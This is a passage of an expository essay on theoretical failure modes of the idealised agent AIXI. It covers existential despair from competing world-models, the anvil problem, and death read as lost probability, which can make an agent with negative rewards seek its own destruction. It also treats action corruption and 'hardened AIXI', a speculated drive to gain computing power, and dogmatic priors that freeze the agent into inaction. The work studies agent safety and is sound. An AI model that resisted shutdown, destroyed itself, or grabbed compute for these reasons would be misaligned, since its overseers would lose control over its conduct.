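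A difference of a few hundred bits would still be too large. In the earlier example, the useful plan earned 1,000 extra units under Model 1 and the silly string earned one unit under Model 3, whose extra clause was 100 bits long. Since $2^{10}$ is about 1,000, the two plans are equally good when Model 1 is 110 bits longer than Model 2. At 150 bits, the silly string is favoured by a factor of about $10^{12}$. Exceptions become a little longer as the machine ages and uses up the short strings. After a billion outputs, an untried string may need about 30 bits instead of 19, which moves the break-even point to about 121. So a few dozen bits make the difference between sensible and hopeless behaviour, and nobody has estimated the two models' lengths nearly that accurately.

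The programs' lengths also depend on the universal machine. Changing the machine can shift a program's length by a constant, and that constant can exceed 10,000 bits. If the machine had a built-in instruction for writing the agent's output to W2, Model 1 would need almost no extra bits. In his discussion of bad priors, Wyeth accepts that the choice of universal machine encodes some knowledge, since a concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another. A designer could therefore choose a machine that makes Model 1 short, but would have to know the physics well enough to locate the wire in it.

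### Actions as free inputs

In a comment under Christiano's post, Wyeth objects that Christiano misdescribes AIXI, whose environment programs receive the actions as inputs and so do not have to explain them. In a 2025 post, Wyeth concludes that as long as the machine sees its actuators' behaviour match its own record, its choices explain its actions perfectly, and this explanation is "strictly simpler than any physical explanation". He thinks Christiano's argument applies mainly to agents that predict their actions and percepts as a single sequence, and to worlds that can corrupt AIXI's actions. He regards the second case as an opportunity and addresses it with a version of AIXI that recomputes its past actions.

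He is right about the definition, but it doesn't follow that Model 1 is shorter than Model 2. Model 2 is also an AIXI environment, so it receives the actions as input, but it ignores them. Its simulated circuits produce the same outputs again, but this doesn't make the program longer, and AIXI's prior penalises length, not computing time. Suppose that the laws of physics and the starting state take 1,000 bits and reading W1 takes another 500. Model 2 is then 1,500 bits long. Model 1 needs the same 1,500 bits to predict what the camera shows, plus the code that connects the outputs to W2. If the machine had to explain only its actions, its own choices would be the shorter explanation. But it has to explain its percepts, and in Christiano's simple universe the physics that explains the percepts also produces the actions.

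Commenters in 2011 raised a much simpler world in which programs clearly benefit from receiving the machine's outputs as input. In that world, a repeater sends each output straight back as the next percept. A program that copies its input is tiny, while one that recomputes the outputs from physics must include all of physics. Wyeth and Hutter study the same environment. Their proof relies on AIXI's mixture always keeping at least a fixed positive weight on the copying program, whatever actions the agent takes. A mixture that also predicts the actions lacks this guarantee.

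But Christiano's argument starts from a machine that has learned physics, and a machine connected only to a repeater has no reason to learn it. If a camera supplies the rest of the percept, the program needs physics to predict the camera's data, and that physics also predicts the echo. Christiano gave roughly this reply. He thought that having to explain the machine's inputs would cancel any saving from using its outputs.

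Wyeth's objection is stronger when physics does not determine the outputs. Suppose the machine sometimes uses a quantum coin flip to decide whether to light its lamp. A program that ignores the outputs can only give each result a probability of one half, so it loses one bit of its lead each time the camera shows a result. (Listing the results in advance doesn't help, because each entry makes the program one bit longer.) Model 1 reads the result from its input, so it loses nothing. After 10,000 visible flips it has caught up with Model 2, and after another 10,000 it is 10,000 bits ahead. Model 3 also falls behind Model 1.

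In a rival program, the outputs could determine only the results of the coin flips, with physics determining everything else. The program would have to locate the coin, though, which probably takes about as many bits as locating the wire. Unless locating the coin takes far fewer bits, adding a silly exception to this program makes it longer than Model 1, and Model 1 determines what the machine does on its other cycles.

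Free actions can close the gap in length only if the physics leaves more bits of the outputs unspecified than are needed to connect the outputs to the wire. In Christiano's deterministic universe, which contains a computable machine, the physics specifies all of the outputs, so the objection fails.

### A machine that would have to simulate itself

One commenter doubted that a computable approximation could ever use Model 2. The machine would have to run Model 2 to predict what follows from an output of 0. But Model 2 simulates the machine, which is itself running Model 2 to make the same prediction, so the simulations never end. Christiano agreed that an approximation cannot simulate itself. The commenter asked whether this meant that no approximation would ever consider a world containing itself, in which case existential despair could not arise.

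Size alone makes an exact self-simulation impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains that an agent modelling its environment in every detail would have to model itself in every detail, and this self-model would be as big as the whole agent. Hutter's bounded agent AIXI*tl* also lacks the time to simulate itself, since it considers only programs that take at most $t$ steps per cycle but needs about $t\cdot2^l$ steps itself. A comment on *World-models containing self-models* notes more generally that neither Solomonoff induction nor its naive bounded version is among its own hypotheses.

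The machine cannot run Model 2, but it can store the text of the program, which may be quite short, and reason about it. Christiano answered this kind of doubt by saying that people cannot simulate themselves either, yet still believe that physics governs what they do. Whether this answer works depends on how the machine evaluates a program whose predictions it cannot compute.

The first case is a machine that judges programs only by running them. It might use a rough version of Model 2, which predicts the outputs from what such machines usually do, much as a good player can often guess a chess program's next move. Suppose that each output is a single bit with a visible effect, and that the rough version predicts it with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. The rough version then loses an average of about 0.29 bits per output to Model 1, which reads the output from its input. A lead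 of 10,000 bits over Model 1 therefore lasts for about 35,000 outputs, or roughly an hour at ten outputs per second. With 99% accuracy and matching confidence, it lasts for about 124,000 outputs, or three and a half hours. In this machine, free inputs have the effect Wyeth expects even if physics determines every output, because the machine cannot compute what physics determines.

A machine that can reason about programs without running them can work out that its circuits obey physics and that an exact simulation would therefore get every output right. Its wrong guesses then reflect its lack of computing time and are not evidence against Model 2, so Model 2 keeps its lead. Christiano expects a good method of inference to work roughly this way. The regress stops such a machine from using Model 2 to predict its next output, but not from believing that Model 2 is true.

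### Exact AIXI and its approximations

For exact AIXI, the regress becomes a mathematical barrier to Model 2. No program computes AIXI's policy, so no program can simulate a device that carries it out, and the hypothesis class doesn't contain the exact form of Model 2. The class can still contain a version of Model 1 that reads AIXI's outputs from its input instead of simulating the inside of the box. This works as long as nothing else inside the box, such as heat, affects what the camera sees in an incomputable way. A program that ignores the outputs in its input has to predict them, and it loses weight whenever it predicts wrongly or splits its probability between several outputs. If every short program keeps failing to predict AIXI's outputs, Model 1 eventually gains more weight than the programs that ignore them.

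AIXI is incomputable, which means that no program gives its action for every possible history, but its actions in one particular history may still be easy to predict. If the best policy is to keep the lamp lit, AIXI might output 1 in every cycle, and a short program could predict a lit lamp without reading the outputs. Versions of that program with silly exceptions added might then outweigh Model 1.

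When Christiano's machine tries a magic string, Model 2 correctly predicts that the lamp will flicker, because the simulated circuits produce the string too. When exact AIXI tries one, by contrast, the lamp flickers and AIXI discards the program that predicted it would stay lit. Any replacement has to account for the flicker, so it is longer or less certain, unless the experiments themselves follow a simple pattern. Erratic behaviour therefore tends to produce the evidence that would end it. An exception that predicts punishment for any departure from routine is a bigger problem, because AIXI may never test it.

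Wyeth is therefore right that Christiano's argument doesn't establish that exact AIXI would fall into existential despair. The same defence doesn't automatically extend to approximations of AIXI. A commenter on Wyeth's post noted that a proof about one approximation needs further theorems before it applies to another, and Wyeth thought this was a good point. He originally titled the post "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI" but later described that as a drastic overstatement, and he now holds that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough.

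Approximations that score programs only by running them are fairly safe from this particular failure, provided that they can see the effects of their outputs. Their limited computing power protects them, so they may lose this protection as they become more capable. Approximations that can reason about programs they cannot run remain exposed. Neither the regress nor the irrelevance of Model 2's weight helps them, and cancelling would help only if it were almost exact. They might still avoid the failure if connecting the outputs to W2 adds little more complexity than an arbitrary exception, or if their outputs include enough genuine randomness for Model 1 to catch up.

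## Damage to its own hardware, and what death means to AIXI

Existential despair could only affect a machine that had learned enough physics to predict its own circuits, but the machine could wreck those circuits long before then. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the anvil problem. In the thought experiment, engineers give a close approximation of AIXI a robot arm, reward it for scientific discoveries and let it design experiments. It drops an anvil on its computer to see what happens.

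AIXI could do this because it is a dualist. As Wyeth and Hutter put it, no hypothesis it considers allows events in the environment to overwrite its policy. AIXI can learn that anvils flatten computers, that a broken camera sends black images and that a severed arm doesn't move. It could even find the computer that runs it and notice that the contents of the memory chips match its own calculations. But crushing the chips doesn't end those calculations under any of its hypotheses. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a dialogue posted on LessWrong, considers an AIXI with a sensor pointed at its own memory cells. It could predict the sensor's readings and still be confident that bodily damage would never corrupt its memories. Another contributor to the site remarked that such a machine would place no value on stopping a cosmic ray from damaging the code that does its induction. It might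 shield the chip, but only if it noticed that flipped bits tended to precede lower rewards.

An anonymous AIXI specialist argued in the theory's defence that AIXI can predict seeing only black and receiving the lowest reward for ever after the crash, which should deter it about as well as a belief in death. The specialist added that any learner, human or not, may drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is a bad idea. This second point is correct, because when worlds can contain traps, no agent does well in all of them. One computable world can permanently punish an action that another permanently rewards. So an agent that destroys itself out of ignorance is not evidence against dualism.

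Suppose AIXI has watched anvils crush a hundred computers of its own design, and every one stopped working. A person in that position would expect the same to happen to them. AIXI would also expect the next computer to stop working, even if it is the one running AIXI. But in the simplest programs that connect AIXI's outputs to the output wire, those outputs set the wire's voltage directly, so its choices still affect the wire after the computer is crushed. AIXI also has hypotheses in which its actions stop having any effect once the computer is crushed, but the hundred crushed computers give it no reason to prefer them.

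### Human dualists and pain

Hutter doesn't believe that AIXI would drop the anvil. According to Wyeth, who has discussed it with him at length, Hutter's reason is that Cartesian dualism is not a problem for humans in practice. For most of history people believed that they had immaterial souls, but they still mostly avoided damaging their bodies.

Readers of Wyeth's account replied that people avoided damaging their bodies because it hurt, whatever they believed about souls. People who can't feel pain do behave rather like the agent with the anvil. Some walk on an injured foot until it turns septic and they lose the leg, and others jump off roofs to impress their friends. One reader added that dualism did cause trouble for humans. If death leads to heaven, a newly baptised believer has a reason to die before sinning again, and this reader thought that early Christianity had to declare suicide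 a sin to remove that reason.

Engineers could give AIXI something like pain. Hutter suggests that a human watch the agent and press a reward button when it behaves well. In Bensinger's dialogue, a defender of AIXI proposes lowering the reward a little as the agent starts to lift the anvil, and raising it as the agent backs away from a volcano. The opposing speaker points out that punishing the agent after the anvil has landed would be too late. The signal therefore has to come early, as pain often does. Wyeth argues that sensors in a robot body could supply it, and that nobody would need to explain to AIXI what its body is, because it would learn to avoid the signal long before it knew what the signal meant.

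This would probably prevent many accidents. But the agent would learn that lifting anvils lowers its reward without learning that a crushed computer stops computing. The lesson extends to other dangers only as far as they resemble the ones the engineers thought of. Radiation that slowly damages the processor might not trigger any sensor, and the expected reward from a discovery could outweigh a modest penalty. The agent also has to survive its training, so someone has to keep it away from real anvils in the meantime.

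Wyeth's separate answer to the point about heaven was that AIXI doesn't believe in one. If its stream of percepts ends, the mathematics assigns zero reward for ever.

### The missing probability

The zero comes from AIXI's use of semimeasures, whose probabilities may sum to less than one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the usual formal reading, in which a semimeasure describes a random string that may be finite or infinite, and the shortfall after a prefix $x$ is the probability that the string ends there.

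Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability of its own death. Write $h$ for the history before cycle $t$. After action $a_t$, environment $\nu$ has a measure loss of

$$L_\nu(h\,a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h\,a_t),$$

which is the probability that no percept arrives. A policy takes a history that ends in a percept and returns an action. Without a new percept it has nothing to work on, so the cycle stops. The agent takes no more actions and sees nothing more, and this is all that "death" means here.

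The same paper compares this with a more familiar model of death, a state that the agent can never leave and in which it always receives the same percept. The two are equivalent for an agent that maximises reward, provided that the reward in the death state is exactly 0. Adding a death percept to the environment and giving it the missing probability adds a term to each policy's expected reward for every future cycle the agent might spend dead. Each of these terms is a probability multiplied by 0, so every policy keeps the value it had before.

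This 0 is a side effect of adding up rewards only over percepts that arrive. Nobody chose it or wrote it into AIXI's code as a value for death. Its consequences depend on the other rewards.

### The same choice on two reward scales

Suppose an agent knows its environment and plans ten cycles ahead. It can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.6 in every cycle. It can cross a bridge, which kills it immediately with probability one half and otherwise leads to a place where it receives 0.9 in every cycle. Or it can jump off a cliff, after which it receives no more percepts. The designers first use rewards between 0 and 1, then subtract 1 from every reward so that they lie between −1 and 0.

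| Option | Total with rewards in [0, 1] | Total with rewards in [−1, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × (−0.4) = −4 |
| Cross the bridge | ½ × 10 × 0.9 = 4.5 | ½ × 10 × (−0.1) = −0.5 |
| Jump | 0 | 0 |

The agent stays where it is on the first scale and jumps on the second, where the order of the three options is reversed.

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. If all the probabilities summed to one, each option would lose 10 and the order would stay the same. Here an option loses 1 only for each cycle in which the agent expects to be alive, so staying loses 10, the bridge loses 5 and jumping loses nothing. In general, adding a constant $c$ to the rewards adds $c$ times the expected number of cycles survived, so a negative $c$ penalises survival. Smaller shifts can also change the agent's choice. If the designers subtract 0.5, staying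 is worth 1, the bridge 2 and jumping 0, so the agent risks the bridge.

Martin and colleagues prove results for two extreme cases, both for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If rewards are bounded and always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. A designer can prevent this reversal by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward, so that shifting all the rewards shifts the reward for death too.

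They also suggest a use for the reversal. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. The designers would not have to specify a forbidden condition that a clever agent might get around. They call the proposal tentative, since an agent that wants to die is itself dangerous and would need a reasonably safe way to do so. The proof also assumes that the agent knows which actions are fatal, and a learning agent would have to find this out without dying.

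The one-line formula for AIXI penalises death more heavily than the calculation above. It counts only programs that print every percept up to the horizon, so a program that gives a reward of 0.9 in each of nine cycles and then stops contributes nothing. Martin and colleagues use a definition that adds up rewards cycle by cycle, which would count a total reward of 8.1 for the same program. Both definitions give the totals in the table, because the agent there dies either immediately or not at all.

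Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that reading a semimeasure's missing probability as total ignorance of what comes next is just as natural as reading it as death. They compute expected utilities with Choquet integrals, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. A cautious calculation gives the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. With rewards in [0, 1], that is a reward of 0 in every remaining cycle, and the first column of the table doesn't change. With rewards in [−1, 0], it is −1 in every remaining cycle. Staying is then worth −4, the bridge −5.5 and jumping −10, so the agent chooses to stay under either reward scale. Wyeth and Hutter's approach includes the standard cycle-by-cycle value as a special case, but they also find that Choquet integrals can't express every way of assigning utilities to death.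 The death-seeking agent therefore results from reading the missing probability as death, the reading built into AIXI's usual definition of value.

### What survival does to the agent's beliefs

So far the agent has known its risks, but AIXI has to estimate them from experience, which contains no deaths. Martin and colleagues show the effect by comparing a risky environment $\mu$ with a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which produces the same percepts with the same relative probabilities but never stops. When the agent survives a cycle in which it had probability $L$ of dying under $\mu$, the odds of $\mu$ against its twin are multiplied by $1-L$. These odds can never grow, because only the agent's death would favour $\mu$, and the agent learns nothing from its death.

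Suppose AIXI is in a world that kills it with probability 10% in every cycle, whatever it does, and that it starts out thinking this world a thousand times as likely as the safe twin. If it survives 66 cycles, it considers the two about equally likely. If it survives 200, it favours the safe twin by more than a million to one. The next cycle is still as dangerous as the first, and the agent's confidence comes entirely from having survived the earlier ones.

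The update itself is valid, and an onlooker with the same prior who watched only this agent would reach the same conclusion. But an onlooker who watched a thousand such agents would see about 999 of them die within 66 cycles, and the dead agents can't revise their beliefs the other way. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

They also prove that in any computable environment, safe or risky, and for any sequence of actions, AIXI's estimate of the probability of dying in the next cycle tends to zero. The theorem assumes that the agent keeps surviving. If the risk of death is a constant 10% per cycle, the probability of surviving for ever is zero, so the theorem can only describe the beliefs of agents that happen to survive, for as long as they do.

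It also applies only to the actions the agent takes. Suppose that walking along the cliff is perfectly safe and that jumping is certain death. With non-negative rewards, an AIXI that already believes jumping is fatal never jumps. Walking doesn't help it tell the risky world from the safe twin, because the two differ only in what happens after a jump, so the odds it assigns between them never change. In the paper's summary, AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal".

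If AIXI starts out expecting that a falling anvil will end its percepts, it therefore leaves the anvil alone, meets nothing that would change this belief, and stays cautious. If it is reckless enough to work every day under a badly secured anvil, it gradually stops expecting harm and becomes more reckless.

It is unclear whether AIXI would start with the right expectation. A program that stops at one particular event may need extra code to do so, and the agent has never observed a stop that could justify the extra length. But a program that simulates physics and reads percepts off a wire might stop, or print zeros, as soon as the wire is gone, depending on how it reads the wire. Wyeth thinks that under some conditions AIXI would expect its percepts to end when its body is destroyed, but nobody has proved what those conditions are.

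### Tampering that leaves the agent running

Death in this sense is the end of the percepts, but much damage doesn't end them. Someone could push an electrode into the computer and make it send bad actions while the camera keeps working. Wyeth calls interference action corruption when it makes the action carried out differ from the one the agent chose. He thinks an agent that handled action corruption sensibly could probably learn to leave anvils alone, with some guidance from its engineers.

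AIXI as usually defined does not handle the corruption of its actions sensibly. It keeps a record of the actions that were carried out and plans the best continuation from there. Wyeth compares it to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over. The friend's mistakes aren't evidence about the rules of the game. After the electrode comes out, AIXI treats its own corrupted actions in the same way.

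His alternative ignores the record. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's ordinary policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties so that it always gives a definite action. From the percepts alone, the modified agent works out what it would have done in each past cycle:

$$a^*(e)_t := \pi\bigl(a^*(e)_{<t}\;e_{<t}\bigr).$$

It starts with the first action, uses that and the first percept to compute the second, and continues up to the present. It then acts as if these were the actions it had taken. The recomputation multiplies the running time by about the number of cycles so far, but a version that accepts nearly optimal actions is no harder to compute in principle than before. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls the modified agent "hardened AIXI". (Self-reflective AIXI, a later design, is unsure of its own future actions and deals with corruption differently.)

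Suppose the agent would choose to light a lamp in each of four cycles, and engineers switch on an electrode in the second.

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | off | on | off | off |
| Action carried out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp | lit | dark | lit | lit |
| Action on ordinary AIXI's record | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action that hardened AIXI recomputes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary AIXI has nothing to explain, because the lamp matched the record in every cycle. Hardened AIXI has to explain why the lamp stayed dark in cycle 2 although the action was 1. If it could also see the electrode, it has the beginnings of a theory about how currents in that computer affect its actions.

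This difference also explains why Wyeth and Hutter had disagreed about the anvil for so long. They eventually found they were using slightly different definitions of what AIXI does after a history it would not have chosen. The anonymous specialist's defence seems to rest on the same point. He imagined a world in which, after cycle 718, choosing one action has the effect of another, and said that AIXI could learn this like any other computable rule. But AIXI could learn it only if it remembered which action it chose, because an agent that remembers only the action carried out would see nothing unusual.

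### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth's theorem says that tampering with hardened AIXI is equivalent to putting ordinary AIXI in a different world. Let $f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}\,a_t,\,e_{<t})$ be the probability that action $a'_t$ is carried out when the agent chooses $a_t$, given what has happened so far. Write $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ for hardened AIXI with its actions corrupted by $f$. The tampering can also be moved into the environment, which gives a new environment $\mu_f$ that receives the chosen actions and corrupts them itself:

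$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) := \sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\,e_{<i}).$$

A superscript shows which policy is interacting with the environment. The theorem is then

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}\,e_{1:t}) \;=\; \mu_f^{\,\pi}\bigl(a^*(e)_{1:t}\,e_{1:t}\bigr).$$

The left side is the probability that the tampered-with agent receives the percepts $e_{1:t}$ in the real world. The right side is the probability that ordinary, untampered-with AIXI receives the same percepts in a world whose rules include the tampering. The two agents therefore also have the same expected reward.

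The proof is a short substitution. Hardened AIXI's choice in each cycle depends only on the percepts, so a given string of percepts $e$ always leads it to choose the actions $a^*(e)$. Substituting these into the formula for the corrupted agent gives the definition of $\mu_f$ with $a^*(e)$ as its input. Wyeth adds a corollary for an agent that can see itself in a mirror. If each percept contains an image that shows the agent which action was carried out, it can also see how the tampering changed its actions.

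The theorem requires a deterministic policy, so the agent needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. The equation holds for any $f$, but AIXI can only be expected to learn the tampering if $f$ is computable, since otherwise $\mu_f$ may lie outside its hypothesis class. The computability requirement excludes some ordinary kinds of damage. Suppose, for example, that the electrode alters the agent's memory of its percepts, and the computer then applies AIXI's policy correctly to the false memory. The resulting action depends on what AIXI would do after a different history, and no program computes that in general.

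In Wyeth's interpretation, hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable action corruption. "Optimally" here means as well as AIXI would do in $\mu_f$, and AIXI can make fatal mistakes in a world it hasn't yet learned. The theorem turns damage to the agent into an ordinary fact about its environment, but it doesn't establish how soon the agent will discover that fact.

### From electrodes to anvils

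Wyeth's argument about the anvil assumes that engineers, before giving the machine a powerful arm, show it plenty of data about the outside world and tamper with its computer in ways that do no lasting harm. Because the tampering follows the laws of physics, a program that already contains those laws needs little extra code to predict when the agent's actions will be corrupted, so the agent gives such programs more weight. Having learned what small currents do to its actions, the agent can work out what an anvil would do. It predicts permanent corruption, possibly with a reward of 0 for ever, and decides against the experiment without having to believe that its choices depend on the computer.

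This argument is sensible but unproven. It assumes that the simplest account of a few reversible disturbances also covers a crushed processor, which the agent has never experienced. This is plausible because AIXI is good at finding simple accounts, and physics provides one here. The argument also assumes that the agent wants to avoid the outcome. With rewards in [−1, 0], a reward of 0 for ever is the best possible result, so the same inference would lead the agent to pick up the anvil.

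Teaching the agent so much about its own hardware might bring back the original problem. The agent might settle on a program that ignores its choices, like Christiano's Model 2, and conclude that it is only a passive observer.

Wyeth answers that the two kinds of explanation predict well in different cycles. Physics predicts the lamp while the electrode is on, and the recomputed action doesn't. When the electrode is off, the recomputed action predicts the lamp perfectly, but predicting AIXI's choices from the physics of its circuits is very hard, and no program can do it in general for exact AIXI. So the hypothesis that AIXI's choices matter gains weight only in the cycles where they do, and the agent can use physics for the rest.

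This is a good answer for exact AIXI, for the same reasons that protect it from despair. An approximation that can reason about programs without running them might still decide that physics explains its normal choices as well. The other half of Wyeth's argument also fails for an approximation, because it requires the agent to recompute its past actions with perfect certainty. Approximations usually improve with more computing time, so an agent that rechecks a thousand old choices, with more time for each than it had originally, might now disagree with twenty of them. Those twenty look exactly like corruption, even though nobody tampered with them. If they come mostly from periods when the computer was slow, the agent may conclude that more computing power reduces corruption and try to get more. Wyeth considers this possible for some approximations but hasn't been able to prove it, because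 the successive approximations might not converge smoothly.

Wyeth is also unsure whether hardened AIXI could discover that it is part of the world merely by seeing that computers exist. It learns about its hardware only from interference that affects its results, although he couldn't think of a case where this limitation would harm it in practice. Upgrades may be more difficult for it than damage. One reader pointed out that an agent can roughly predict the effect of losing half its computing power, but can't work out what a version of itself ten times as capable would choose. Wyeth agreed, and considers it an open question whether hardened AIXI could sensibly pursue more computing power at all.

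## Inaction caused by the agent's prior beliefs

The wrong prior can make an ideal agent stop acting even if the agent knows nothing about its own hardware. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable rule of behaviour, including "always output 0", there is a universal prior, which they call dogmatic, that makes AIXI follow the rule for as long as the rule earns more than a chosen minimum reward. Unlike an agent in existential despair, which believes that its actions change nothing, an agent with a dogmatic prior believes that it will lose all future reward if it deviates from the rule even once.

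### When obeying beats exploring

Suppose AIXI runs a greenhouse and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each cycle. If it outputs 0, it leaves the greenhouse alone and earns 0.2 per cycle on average, because some plants survive without help. Under an ordinary universal prior, AIXI expects 0.9 per cycle from the best plan for watering and heating.

The prior can also include a threat, which is an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent outputs 0. After any other output, it gives a reward of 0 for ever, a state that Leike and Hutter call hell. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 whether or not the threat is real. The useful plan is worth 0.9 if the threat is not real and 0 if it is.

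| Weight on the threat | Value of doing nothing | Value of the useful plan | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.9 | Useful plan |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.45 | Useful plan |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.225 | Useful plan |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.18 | Do nothing |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.009 | Do nothing |

The choice changes at a weight of about 78%. In the lever example, AIXI gave up a little immediate reward for information that it could use on the next pull. Here the experiment might send AIXI to hell, where it would lose every later reward and could not use what it had learned.

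The general theorem uses $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, the average reward per cycle that an agent with prior $\xi$ expects from policy $\pi$ after history $h$. The average gives less weight to distant cycles and lies between 0 and 1. Take any computable policy $\pi$, any universal prior $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$. Then there is another universal prior $\xi'$ such that, after every history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$ and for which

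$$V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon,$$

the action $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal one under $\xi'$.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves this with the mixture $\xi'=\varepsilon\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the threat. Obeying has value $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, which exceeds $\varepsilon$. Deviating yields no reward under $\rho$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most $\varepsilon$. The mixture is still universal because every computable environment keeps positive weight. Setting $\varepsilon=0.01$ gives the bottom row of the table.

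The agent can still escape inaction if its expected reward falls low enough. If pests killed most of the plants and AIXI came to expect only 0.005 from doing nothing, it would try the useful plan because it would have little left to lose. A trainer could therefore get the agent to act by withholding rewards, but if $\varepsilon$ were $10^{-30}$, even a slight hope of future reward would keep it inactive. If the agent has a finite lifetime, a suitable prior can rule out this escape completely. There are then only finitely many possible histories, and the expected reward under the ordinary prior is positive after each of them, so some $\varepsilon$ is smaller than all of these expectations. With that $\varepsilon$, AIXI outputs 0 until its last cycle, however badly this turns out.

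In another example from Leike and Hutter, AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI keeps following that policy and earns a third of the possible reward, although random guessing would earn half.

This agent makes no mistake by its own prior. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, and with a dogmatic prior, the agent that does nothing meets this standard. Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has the same weakness because it averages a policy's rewards over all environments using a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that under a suitable universal prior, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

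### Why experience doesn't remove the threat

As long as the agent outputs 0, it can't learn that it isn't in such a world. AIXI lowers the weight of an environment only when that environment predicts the percepts worse than others do, and here the threat and the ordinary prior give every percept the same probability. If the threat starts with 99% of the weight, it still has 99% after a million cycles of outputting 0.

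A single deviation from inaction would test the agent's belief, but the agent deviates only if it already thinks the risk is worth taking. Meanwhile, its on-policy predictions can become perfect, so it knows exactly how many plants survive when it does nothing. In Christiano's Model 3, an odd hypothesis also steers the agent, but that hypothesis predicts a reward for trying something, and trying it shows that the prediction is false.

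In the discussion of death, the same reasoning kept AIXI away from the cliff, which was sensible. The agent depends on its prior to tell the two cases apart.

### Other priors that stop the agent

A dogmatic prior makes one action look much better than the others. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, which makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. On their machine, every program begins with a string of $m$ bits, and the machine flips the agent's output in each cycle where this string has a 1. For every program in which watering helps in cycle 5, there is an equally long one in which not watering helps. The agent can't use cycle 4 to learn which is true in cycle 5, because a separate bit controls each cycle. All policies therefore have the same value, so the agent does nothing if the programmer's tie-breaking rule picks 0. Leike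 and Hutter call this machine unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime.

Another construction in Leike's thesis, the Gödel prior, stops Hutter's bounded agent AIXI*tl*. Before it acts, AIXI*tl* searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a program never overestimates the reward its policy will earn, and it uses only programs with such a proof. The thesis describes a universal machine that also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the machine never finds one and works like any other universal machine. But Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no proof can rule out the impossible value, and AIXI*tl* is left without any program it can use.

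### The search for a natural machine

One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. In an ordinary programming language, "if any output so far was not 0, set the reward to 0" might add 100 bits to a program. The threat would then have a weight of about $2^{-100}$, far too little to stop AIXI from watering the plants. An ordinary language is therefore unlikely to produce the greenhouse case by accident, but nobody has proved that any particular language is safe.

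*Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that the probabilities any two universal machines assign to a string differ by at most a constant factor. That bound is good enough for prediction, but a factor of 100 can determine whether an agent tends the greenhouse or never touches it.

One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a chosen reference machine can each emulate the other with a short program. This test is weak, because the dogmatic machine might well pass it. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, a program for the ordinary machine needs at most $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, which is seven bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. A program that emulates the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, but the last two can be as short as "always output 0" and "0.01". Leike and Hutter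 also note that the proposal only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by rating all machines according to how easily they emulate one another. He looked for a stable distribution over them and proved that none exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that any definition of a class of natural machines must not allow arbitrary weights on universal machines or their mixtures. This condition excludes some candidates but doesn't identify a natural machine.

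### Training

Engineers could instead override the agent's output and make it water the plants. Once the agent received a positive reward, it would discard the threat, which had predicted a reward of 0. Training can remove any threat that the engineers trigger in this way.

But trainers can't test every threat. A million cycles of training can't disprove a threat that applies only from cycle 1,000,001 onwards, so an agent with a universal prior can still give it as much weight as before. Some threats are also real, and trainers should not test those. Training therefore works best when the prior is already fairly sensible and gives the remaining threats little weight.

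### Agents that keep exploring

Even a sensible prior doesn't make AIXI explore for ever. Laurent Orseau proved that under any universal prior there are environments in which AIXI eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough, stops experimenting, and misses a later improvement. (Some later variants of AIXI can also stop exploring because they distrust their own future actions.)

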